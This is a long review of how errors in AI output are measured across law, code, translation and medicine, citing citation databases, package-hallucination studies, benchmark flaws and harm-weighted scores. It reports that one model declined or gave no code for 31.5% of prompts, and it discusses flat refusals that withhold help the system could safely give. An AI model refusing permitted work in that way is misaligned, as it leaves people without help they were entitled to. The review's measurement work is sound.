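Other definitions leave out half-right answers. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to use "hallucination" only for inventing a case, statute or regulation. A company press release defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would exclude any partly true answer. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises a review of legal tech vendors' marketing by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who found that most vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at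 least implicitly.

### What courts catch

Charlotin also keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It had 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. By late November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving lawyers at more than 800.

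The three main labels in the entries are "fabricated", "false quotes" and "misrepresented". Entries also record what the error affected, such as case law, a statute or an exhibit. A filing can have several labels. Of the 50 most recent entries at the end of May, two had no label, and the other 48 break down as follows.

| Labels | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Fabricated and misrepresented | 21 |
| Fabricated only | 12 |
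| Fabricated, false quotes and misrepresented | 5 |
| Fabricated and false quotes | 4 |
| False quotes only | 4 |
| False quotes and misrepresented | 1 |
| Misrepresented only | 1 |

Misrepresentation appears in 28 of the 48 decisions but only once by itself. AI tools probably make this error alone more often than that, since the tools in Magesh and colleagues' test often misdescribed a real case without inventing one. Courts probably notice an invented case first and then check the other citations. Without an invented case, a judge also has less reason to suspect AI, because lawyers misread cases without its help.

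The same bias probably affects other counts of court incidents. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also ranks fabricated citations as the most frequent kind of error up to December 2025, and lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent kinds.

Charlotin's database also leaves out mere allegations and normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI output. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many of those a court checked. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to require courts to report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would make coverage more even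 across courts, but it still wouldn't count errors that no judge noticed.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. (Charlotin has developed a citation checker, so playing the problem down brings no obvious commercial benefit.)

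Part of the fall may disappear as more decisions are found. The database grew by 812 cases between the end of May and late November. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, and the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 640 of those cases were decided in June or later. The other 170 or so would be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

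### Eight generations of ChatGPT

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues were less optimistic, reporting that the number of filings with false citations was growing steadily. Their chart shows a running total, which can't go down. But they also tested the models directly, and those results don't depend on which false citations courts notice.

Researchers gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had once been the default for free users. To make the requests realistic, they worked backwards from filings in which AI had produced false citations. They then looked up the models' more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reporter citation.

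Early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of citations wrong by this test. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, got only 1.23% wrong, but the rate for GPT-5.1 was 6.57%, a rise too large to put down to chance (p = 0.001). These rates sound low until one considers whole documents. The models produced about 11 citations per document on average. If errors were independent, the share of documents with at least one false citation would be

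$$1 - (1 - 0.0123)^{11} \approx 13\% \quad\text{for GPT-4o}, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.0657)^{11} \approx 53\% \quad\text{for GPT-5.1}$$

The real shares are probably lower if errors cluster, as they do in scholarly references. But newer models cite more cases per document than the average used here.

Newer models also cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had over 500 citations from other sources, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. The obscurity of the cases can't easily explain the rise in errors after 2024, because GPT-4o cited the least-known cases and still had the lowest error rates.

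The experiment doesn't settle whether Charlotin is right about the decline in 2026, because the last model it tested is from late 2025 and OpenAI has released much stronger ones since. It also can't detect support errors.

### Finding the errors automatically

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find all five kinds of error. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written text was common, and planted errors in half of them. For example, they created misquotes by replacing a word or two with synonyms, and wrong pincites by citing an earlier page of the same decision.

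Another 300 excerpts came from Dahl and colleagues' dataset, in which language models had described what a court decided. The dataset's labels depend on whether two answers from the same model agree, and by that test 115 of the 300 descriptions were free of hallucination. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw and found only 42 free of hallucination, so at least 73 of the 115 were wrong. Agreement between a model's answers is weak evidence that either is true, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

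The AI checkers could search the web and CourtListener and read the decisions they found. The table shows the results for two of the checkers. Recall is the share of errors that a checker found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were justified.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: non-existent citations | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall: case name mismatches | 100% | 83.8% |
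| Recall: misquotes | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall: content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall: incorrect pincites | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall: all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |

(The 3.6% looks like a misprint for 36%, but the lower figure fits Claude Code's overall recall much better.)

The perfect scores on non-existent citations may overstate GPT-5's ability to spot them, because the planted ones were to reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". An invented case in a real reporter could be harder to spot. Pincites were difficult partly because about a fifth of the decisions that the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, and for many cases only paid databases have the official page numbers.

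Missing records also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. Treating a failed lookup as proof that a citation was invented is the same mistake that inflated İlter's first count of phantom references.

Three in five of GPT-5's warnings were unjustified, and the proportion would probably be higher in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, which is far more than in most real briefs. Suppose a checker has recall $r$ and raises $f$ false alarms for each correct citation. If a share $\pi$ of citations contain an error, then

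$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The published results imply that GPT-5 wrongly flags about 40% of valid citations and Claude Code about 6%. If only 7% of citations were false, close to the rate for GPT-5.1's own documents, precision would fall to roughly 14% for GPT-5 and 42% for Claude Code. These estimates are rough because they assume that false alarms would be equally common in other briefs. GPT-5 misses fewer false citations, but a clerk checking a brief with hundreds of citations might prefer the checker with fewer false alarms.

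### A real rule that doesn't apply

Checks of this kind compare a claim with the source it cites, so they can miss a source that supports the statement in general but is the wrong one for the user's situation. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal.

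Suppose a model tells someone in a civil case against a federal agency that the deadline to appeal is 30 days, and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file. The same answer and citation would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

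Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that evaluators judge each important legal claim by its "warrant", a relation between the claim, an authority and a context, which includes the place, the date and the stage of the case. A claim is warranted if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is still current and has the legal force the answer gives it. They distinguish eight ways a claim can fail to be warranted.

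| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Existence | The case, rule or quotation is invented |
| Attribution | A real source doesn't support the claim |
| Authority status | The answer presents a dissent or a trial court's ruling, for example, as binding law |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong state, country or court |
| Temporality | The rule is out of date or not yet in force |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or a filing requirement |
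| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a mistaken assumption in the question |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although facts or authority are missing |

The eight categories overlap, and one answer can fail in several ways. Taranukhin and Shwartz want graders to record simpler facts about each claim, such as the date and type of the source and how far it supports the claim, and then derive the categories from those facts instead of choosing a category directly.

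The answer in the appeal example would pass a check for existence or relevance, and could pass one that compares a sentence with its citation. But it would count as incorrect under Magesh and colleagues' scheme because 30 days is the wrong deadline. Their definition of misgrounding also covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction. With the warrant framework, a developer would also learn that the system found a relevant rule but failed to check whether it applied.

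The framework also evaluates how a system responds when it can't fully answer. If someone asks how long they have to file a claim against a landlord who won't repair the heating, a good system asks where they live, since the deadline depends on it. A flat refusal contains no false statement, but it withholds help that the system could safely give. Magesh and colleagues would classify the refusal as incomplete, without considering whether a better answer was available.

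Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six questions, writing three answers to each by hand. One answer applied the usual rule, one refused to answer, and one gave only what the law supported. All 18 answers passed the checks for existence and relevance. Under the published labels, 13 also passed the check for warrant, but only seven of those were suitable responses. The difference was mostly due to the six refusals, which made no unwarranted claims but gave too little help.

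The pilot shows that the labels can distinguish answers that simpler checks treat the same. It can't show how common these failures are, because no AI system wrote any of the answers and the researchers designed the questions to bring out the failures. They also don't report whether independent graders would agree on the labels, and they expect less agreement on whether a source supports a claim by inference than on whether the source exists.

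Taranukhin and Shwartz propose next to grade answers from several real systems to 20 to 50 questions, with two people labelling each answer. A first full benchmark of 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time. They accept that the case for the framework would be weaker if its labels rarely changed the verdicts already reached with cheaper measures.

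## Kinds of error in generated code

Code is easier to grade than a legal answer in one respect, because a grader can run it. Most coding benchmarks come with tests that give a program some input and compare its output with the expected output. A program earns its point only if it passes every test. SWE-bench asks AI agents to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), a patch (a set of changes to the code) must pass both the tests that failed before the fix and the tests that already passed, which check whether the patch has broken something else.

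An alternative is to report the share of tests passed. APPS, a 2021 benchmark of programming problems, reported both this share and the strict score. The share gives some credit to a program that works on most inputs, but it counts every test equally.

Suppose a web shop asks two models for code that lets customers download their invoices, and writes ten tests. One program prints an amount as "5" instead of "5.00". The other lets any customer download anyone else's invoices. Each program fails one test, so both get 0 on the strict score and 90% on the share of tests passed. If the shop adds nine tests of number formatting, the program with the formatting fault drops to 9 out of 19 (47%), while the program that leaks invoices rises to 18 out of 19 (95%).

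Unlike the fields of a reference, tests aren't parts of the output, so the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of the code someone would have to rewrite. One misspelt package name can stop a program from starting and make it fail every test, and a program that always answers "no" may pass half of them.

Some researchers report whether code runs at all, which is a weaker kind of partial success. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested six models on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems. GPT-4's code ran without crashing 76.8% of the time but was correct only 47.7% of the time. When another model tried to repair the faulty programs of Gemma2 2B, a small Google model, the share that ran rose from 47.2% to 77.9%, but the share that was correct rose only from 5.9% to 9.7%. Most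 of the repairs turned crashing programs into ones that ran but gave wrong answers, which a user may find harder to notice.

### Three ways to sort the errors

*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of earlier research, sorts errors by what a programmer would observe. The code may break the grammar of the programming language (a syntactic error), crash when it runs (runtime), run but do the wrong thing (functional), or work but be insecure, wasteful or hard to maintain (quality). Lee and colleagues chose observable effects because a grader can apply them without knowing how the model works or why it went wrong. But an effect can depend on the input. For example, a program that uses an undefined variable crashes only on inputs that make it run that line.

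Errors can also be classified by what the code conflicts with. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024; not either of the Liu-led teams that studied scholarly and legal citations) examined 3,120 programs by five models and found 1,212 hallucinations. Of these, 39.6% conflicted with the request, 25.5% with other parts of the same code, and 34.9% with known facts, such as what a library contains. These categories may need different remedies. In a small follow-up experiment, conflicts with the request became less common when the model first refined the requirements or reasoned step by step, as did conflicts with known facts when the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge.

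Some requirements are too obvious for anyone to write down. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses a similar scheme on older models, treats security as one of these. In one example, a model reads a configuration file with `load`, where the original programmer had used `safe_load`. Using `load` can run commands hidden in the file. The request didn't mention security, but the researchers still count this as a conflict with the task.

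Miranda-Pena and colleagues look only at how code uses libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. They call a feature imaginary if the library doesn't exist or lacks the function, or if the function lacks the parameter or can't accept that type of data. Between 8.1% and 40% of responses contained an imaginary feature, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, a model used a real tool for counting words, `CountVectorizer`, but gave it a made-up setting called `punctuation_pattern`. A programmer could delete that setting in seconds, but might have to redesign the program if the whole library were imaginary.

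The paper also lists `use_line_collection`, for the plotting library Matplotlib, as an imaginary parameter. Earlier versions of Matplotlib accepted it, so whether it counts as imaginary depends on which version the checker has installed.

The three schemes classify different things, so a program could have a label from each. The more serious disagreement is over which errors to count. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses three categories: factuality (what is true of the language and its libraries), faithfulness (what the user asked for) and compatibility (what the computer running the code has installed). The table applies three of the schemes to the same four errors.

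| Error | Lee and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing bracket | Syntactic | Factuality | Not a hallucination |
| A made-up function in a real library | Runtime | Factuality or compatibility | Conflict with known facts |
| Only some of the requested features | Functional | Faithfulness | Not a hallucination |
| Correct but slow code | Quality | Faithfulness | Not a hallucination, unless the request mentions speed |

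Gao and colleagues include an entry for a missing bracket, which contradicts their definition of hallucinated code as appearing syntactically correct. They also classify made-up functions inconsistently, putting `np.linear_regression` under factuality and `openai.ChatAPI` under compatibility, although each is a made-up feature of a real library. Their example of faulty logic returns a number if it is positive and reverses its sign otherwise. This correctly calculates an absolute value, so a reader would have to see the request to know whether it is an error.

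Liu and colleagues define hallucination most narrowly, to separate failures to remember or use information from failures of reasoning. In one task, the request says that the second number in a sequence is 3. A program that uses 1 instead contains a hallucination. A program that has the right starting numbers but tries to use a later number before calculating it also fails, but not because of a hallucination. About 37% of the programs they studied passed their tests and 36% contained a hallucination, so at least a quarter failed without containing one. A half-right program that does only part of what the user asked, without contradicting the rest, would be in that group.

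### Packages that don't exist

Invented packages are the closest equivalent in code to invented references. A package is a library that programmers can download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Researchers check each package name in a model's code against the registry and count a name as fabricated if it isn't there.

That sounds simpler than it is, because Python programs often refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. PyYAML, for example, appears in code as `yaml`. A name may also enter the registry after the model wrote it. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) count a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, even if it now works. They reason that the model can't have learned about it.

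Krishna and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. The share of prompts that led to at least one invented Python package ranged from 2.4% for Dracarys, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to 46.2% for IBM's Granite 3.0. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented packages for 3.5% of the Python prompts and 11.0% of the prompts in Rust, a less widely used language.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated another early experiment with newer models. In the original, which used models from 2023 and 2024, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses.

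| Model | Python names invented | JavaScript names invented | All names invented | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, is now level with the commercial ones. But the best of the five models does no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best in the original experiment, which invented 3.6% of package names. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per name and the lowest per response. It declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package.

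These rates are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, although the models' responses are the same. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries, using two methods on two days, and counted a name as absent only if every check agreed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this and a stricter definition reduced the number of invented names from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 names Churilov removed, 189 were correct names for real packages that the registry lists under another name, and 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them. Another 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Churilov couldn't settle 11 cases, and the last was a spelling variant.

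Models tend to invent the same names repeatedly. When the original researchers repeated 500 prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names reappeared every time and 39% never did. Different models also invent the same names. Of the 2,282 distinct names that Churilov's five models invented, 104 were invented by all five. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 42% of the times a model used an invented name. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or applied the same naming conventions where they don't hold.

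Of the 104 shared invented names, 54 differ from a registered package name by a single edit, meaning one character added, removed or changed. Allowing two edits raises the number to 81, but Churilov considers that figure uninformative because the two registries hold about five million names, so almost any plausible string is close to one of them. A person could often guess the right package from a near miss, as with a misspelt title in a reference, but an installer will fetch whatever someone has registered under the misspelt name, including malware.

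### Rust, and what counts as a package name

The rate for Rust looks far worse. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, extracted 48,494 names of crates (Rust's term for packages) from code by six models. They found no such crate for 22.2% of the names, with rates from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. They report that 45.5% of the invented crates are actually existing modules (named sections of a library), mostly from the standard library that comes with Rust. Of the remaining invented names, they found that 86.5% were within five edits of a real crate's name.

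Much of that 22% is probably not invention. The software, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, treats a name before a double colon as a crate, but Rust programmers also write modules and data types that way. After the line `use std::thread;`, `thread::spawn` is correct code, yet `thread` is the most common "invented crate" in the study. Another is `myenum`, which looks like a type defined in the program itself. Five of the ten most common are ordinary Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as `tu32` and `thashset`, so the software may have misread tab characters.

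The rates also barely changed with model size. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with half a billion parameters, had a rate of 20.4%, and a version 64 times as large had 20.1%. That would be surprising if the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge, but not if many came from the extraction software. The finding about near misses is also weak, because five edits is a loose standard for short names. Any two five-letter words are within five edits of each other.

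Python studies have had a milder version of this problem. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, show that some earlier methods counted parts of Python's standard library, such as `math`, as invented because they aren't in the registry. In their tests of small open models, this error raised the measured hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found no cases, so the size of the correction depends on how researchers collect package names. Djire and colleagues asked the models for lists of packages, which may well include `math`.

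A lookup also passes any real package, even one that is useless for the task. Djire and colleagues therefore add a utility score. They wrote each prompt from a real package's description, and they compare the model's recommendations with a list containing that package and others with similar descriptions. The score combines the share of recommendations that are on the list with the share of the list that the model recommended. A model that recommends nothing has a perfect hallucination rate of 0% but a utility score of 0. The list only approximates the set of useful packages, since two packages can do the same job but have quite different descriptions.

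Real packages can also be unsafe. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of the language Go, reports separate rates for packages that don't exist and for real packages with known security flaws. A score that checked only whether packages exist would count the flawed ones as correct.

### Finding errors without running the code

Static analysis tools look for mistakes in a program without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested how well they catch library features that a model has made up. They used two common Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, and rules they generated from the libraries' documentation. Most of the models that wrote the code were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

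The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with imaginary features, depending on the model and the benchmark. But a tool can flag a program for an unrelated reason, which doesn't help anyone fix the imaginary feature, so the researchers inspected 200 failures from each of three benchmarks by hand and judged which ones a static tool could ever catch. The table gives the combined results for Mypy and Pyright.

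| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Better tools could close much of the gap between the last two columns. One weakness of current tools is that they lose track of data as it changes form. In a common data science library, for instance, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object from averaging two. Better tools still won't catch errors that depend on something outside the code, such as a data column that mixes numbers and text.

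The inspection also revealed problems with the benchmarks. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the apparent hallucinations came from unclear questions, such as a request for a "dataset" that didn't specify the format the tests expected. Some tests accepted only one of several valid solutions. For example, a program can set a chart's title in more than one way, but one test checked for it in only one place. The strict score counts all of these as failures by the model.

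### When the tests are wrong

A program can also pass every test and still be half right. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the relevant part of the code from tests that run it but accept a superficially correct result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from SWE-bench. A function in the charting library seaborn fits a curve to pairs of numbers and used to fail if any numbers were missing. The test for the fix only covers pairs with both numbers missing, so a patch that doesn't handle pairs with only one missing can get full marks.

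Estimates of how often incorrect code passes its tests depend on what counts as incorrect. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches by an agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. It also cites a study of three newer systems, in which 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that in the second study, 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the human programmer's fix. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, because a bug may have several acceptable fixes.

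A patch can pass a project's tests and still not meet its maintainers' standards. METR, which studies the abilities of AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches for *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers reviewed each patch as if deciding whether to accept it, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

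That figure already allows for inconsistency among maintainers. The same reviewers looked at 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

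The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it had poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. So the rejected half includes working code that needs tidying up. The reasons also show progress that is missing from the approval rate. The maintainers approved barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many bugs where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one's only fault was code quality.

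METR also tried partial credit, with maintainers rating how far each patch had got towards being acceptable, from 0% to 100%. Maintainers approved 68% of the human patches outright, but about 85% scored at least 80%, which suggests that many of the rejected human patches were near misses. Yet when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' success rates were still only about half their test scores, so strictness about small faults can't explain most of the difference.

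The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

Tests can also fail correct programs. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found valid patches for only one bug. OpenAI found a much bigger problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had previously recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate groups then reviewed them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

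Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, or instructions that left out a requirement the tests enforced. Both faults make correct programs fail. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete programs passed. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the AI review. In some tasks, the instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour.

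Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have been too lenient, or the models may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the original solutions in their training data. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

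The research group Epoch AI is less worried about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for unfair tests. It estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI has concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well, partly because models may have seen the answers, a problem Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover. A flaw rate of 5% to 10% makes little difference when a model fails half of the tasks, but once a model passes more than 90%, flawed tasks could account for most of its remaining failures.

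## The case for weighting errors by harm

In the web shop example, a program that printed "5" instead of "5.00" and a program that leaked customers' invoices each failed one test in ten. Labelling errors by kind distinguishes the two programs, but the shop still has to decide how much worse the leak is. People who hold the fourth view want the score to include that decision by weighting each error in proportion to how much it harms the person who relies on the output.

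The harm an error does can have little to do with how much of the output is wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary of a patient's records that called a narrowed heart valve "severe" when the right word was "moderate". That one word could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, but it would barely change a part count. An all-or-nothing score would mark the summary wrong, but it would do the same for a misspelt street name.

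### Severity weights in translation

Translation agencies and their customers have long used weighted scores. Many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of an EU-funded project in 2014. An evaluator marks every error in a sample of text and gives each one a severity and a type, such as accuracy, terminology or style (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024, *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*).

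| Severity | Meaning | Default multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how clear or usable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Seriously affects how people understand or use the text | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

The penalty per 1,000 words is

$$\frac{1000}{\text{words in sample}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, w_i\, m_j$$

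where $n_{ij}$ is the number of errors of type $i$ and severity $j$, $w_i$ is the weight for that type, and $m_j$ is the multiplier for that severity. The customer sets a limit in advance. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept five points per 1,000 words, which a single major error would use up, while a buyer of technical help pages might accept 28.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues used MQM to re-examine a 2020 machine translation contest. Professional translators marked errors in ten German versions of English news and ten English versions of Chinese news, including some by human translators. The penalty was 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. The researchers dropped the "critical" level because its meaning depends too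 much on context.

The new rankings were very different from the contest's. One German translation, by linguists who had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, rose from tenth place to third. A Chinese-to-English system from DiDi fell from second to ninth.

These changes evidently had more to do with the new raters and procedure than with the weights, though. A separate group of professional translators, who gave each passage a single rating from 0 to 6, also put the reworded translation third and DiDi ninth. Based on an estimate from the published scores, both would keep their places even if a major error counted no more than a minor one, and only closely matched systems would change places.

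Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 points for a major error and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems. That is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking, but it doesn't measure how much a major error harms a reader.

### False facts and missing facts in GAMUT

GAMUT, the benchmark that Meta researchers introduced in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics*, penalises a false statement more than a missing one and gives some facts more weight than others. Its 1,813 questions are about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. A question could be, for example, "What is this dish, and how do I prepare it?" Each question comes with about 15 checks on what a good answer should contain.

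Chen and colleagues at Meta (not the team that trained models with all-or-nothing rewards) calculate the score in three steps.

1. A language model gives one of four verdicts on each check. The answer meets it, partially meets it (by naming the right genus of a plant but not the species, for example), misses it or contradicts it.
2. The checks belong to three tiers of importance: answer-critical, valuable and context. Each tier gets its own score.
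3. A weighted average combines the tiers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If an answer meets $M$ checks in a tier, partially meets $P$, misses $S$ and contradicts $C$, the tier's score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

Suppose an answer meets six answer-critical checks, partially meets two, misses one and contradicts one. Its score for that tier is

$$\frac{6 + 1 - 2}{6 + 2 + 1 + 2} = \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.45$$

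If the answer had left out the false statement, it would have scored 7/10, or 0.70. If it had got that fact right, it would have scored 0.80. A model unsure of the fact would therefore raise its expected score by stating it only if it was at least 71% likely to be right. A penalty of 2.5 points for a wrong answer, under the rule OpenAI's researchers proposed, sets about the same threshold.

If the same answer scored 0.60 on the valuable tier and 0.80 on context, its overall score would be

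$$0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.80 \approx 0.53$$

Swapping the scores for the answer-critical and context tiers would raise the total to 0.71.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the 14 models, 58.7%, which differs from the share of checks it passed. It met 55.2% of the checks, partially met 11.5%, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%. Even for the best model, missing facts were about seven times as common as false ones.

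The penalty for contradictions affects some comparisons between models.

| | Meets | Partially meets | Misses | Contradicts | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 53.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro met more checks, but Claude Opus 4.8 has the higher GAMUT score because it contradicted fewer than half as many and did better on the answer-critical tier. The order also depends on the size of the penalty. A rough calculation that pools all the checks and ignores the tiers puts Claude ahead by 45.7% to 43.5% with a penalty of 2, but Gemini ahead by 52.0% to 49.5% with a penalty of 1. Chen and colleagues got the same or nearly the same order when they repeated the grading with two other language models as judges, but changing the judge doesn't test the weights.

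### When doctors judge the harm

Medicine is a natural place to try harm weighting, because doctors can say what an error might do to a patient. But according to a review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only one of 30 studies of AI summaries in medicine analysed how the model's errors might harm patients.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 revision has 100 cases from ten specialties, plus ten variants of each with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in total. Three doctors independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate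 moderate harm, 7 and 3 indicate mild harm, and 4 to 6 are for actions a doctor could reasonably take or leave out.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer wants to continue taking the drug nivolumab after a serious reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and involving her cancer specialist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion, which counted as a harmful recommendation.

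In a test of 20 language models and four AI tools designed for doctors, following each system's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Even the worst system was better than doing nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

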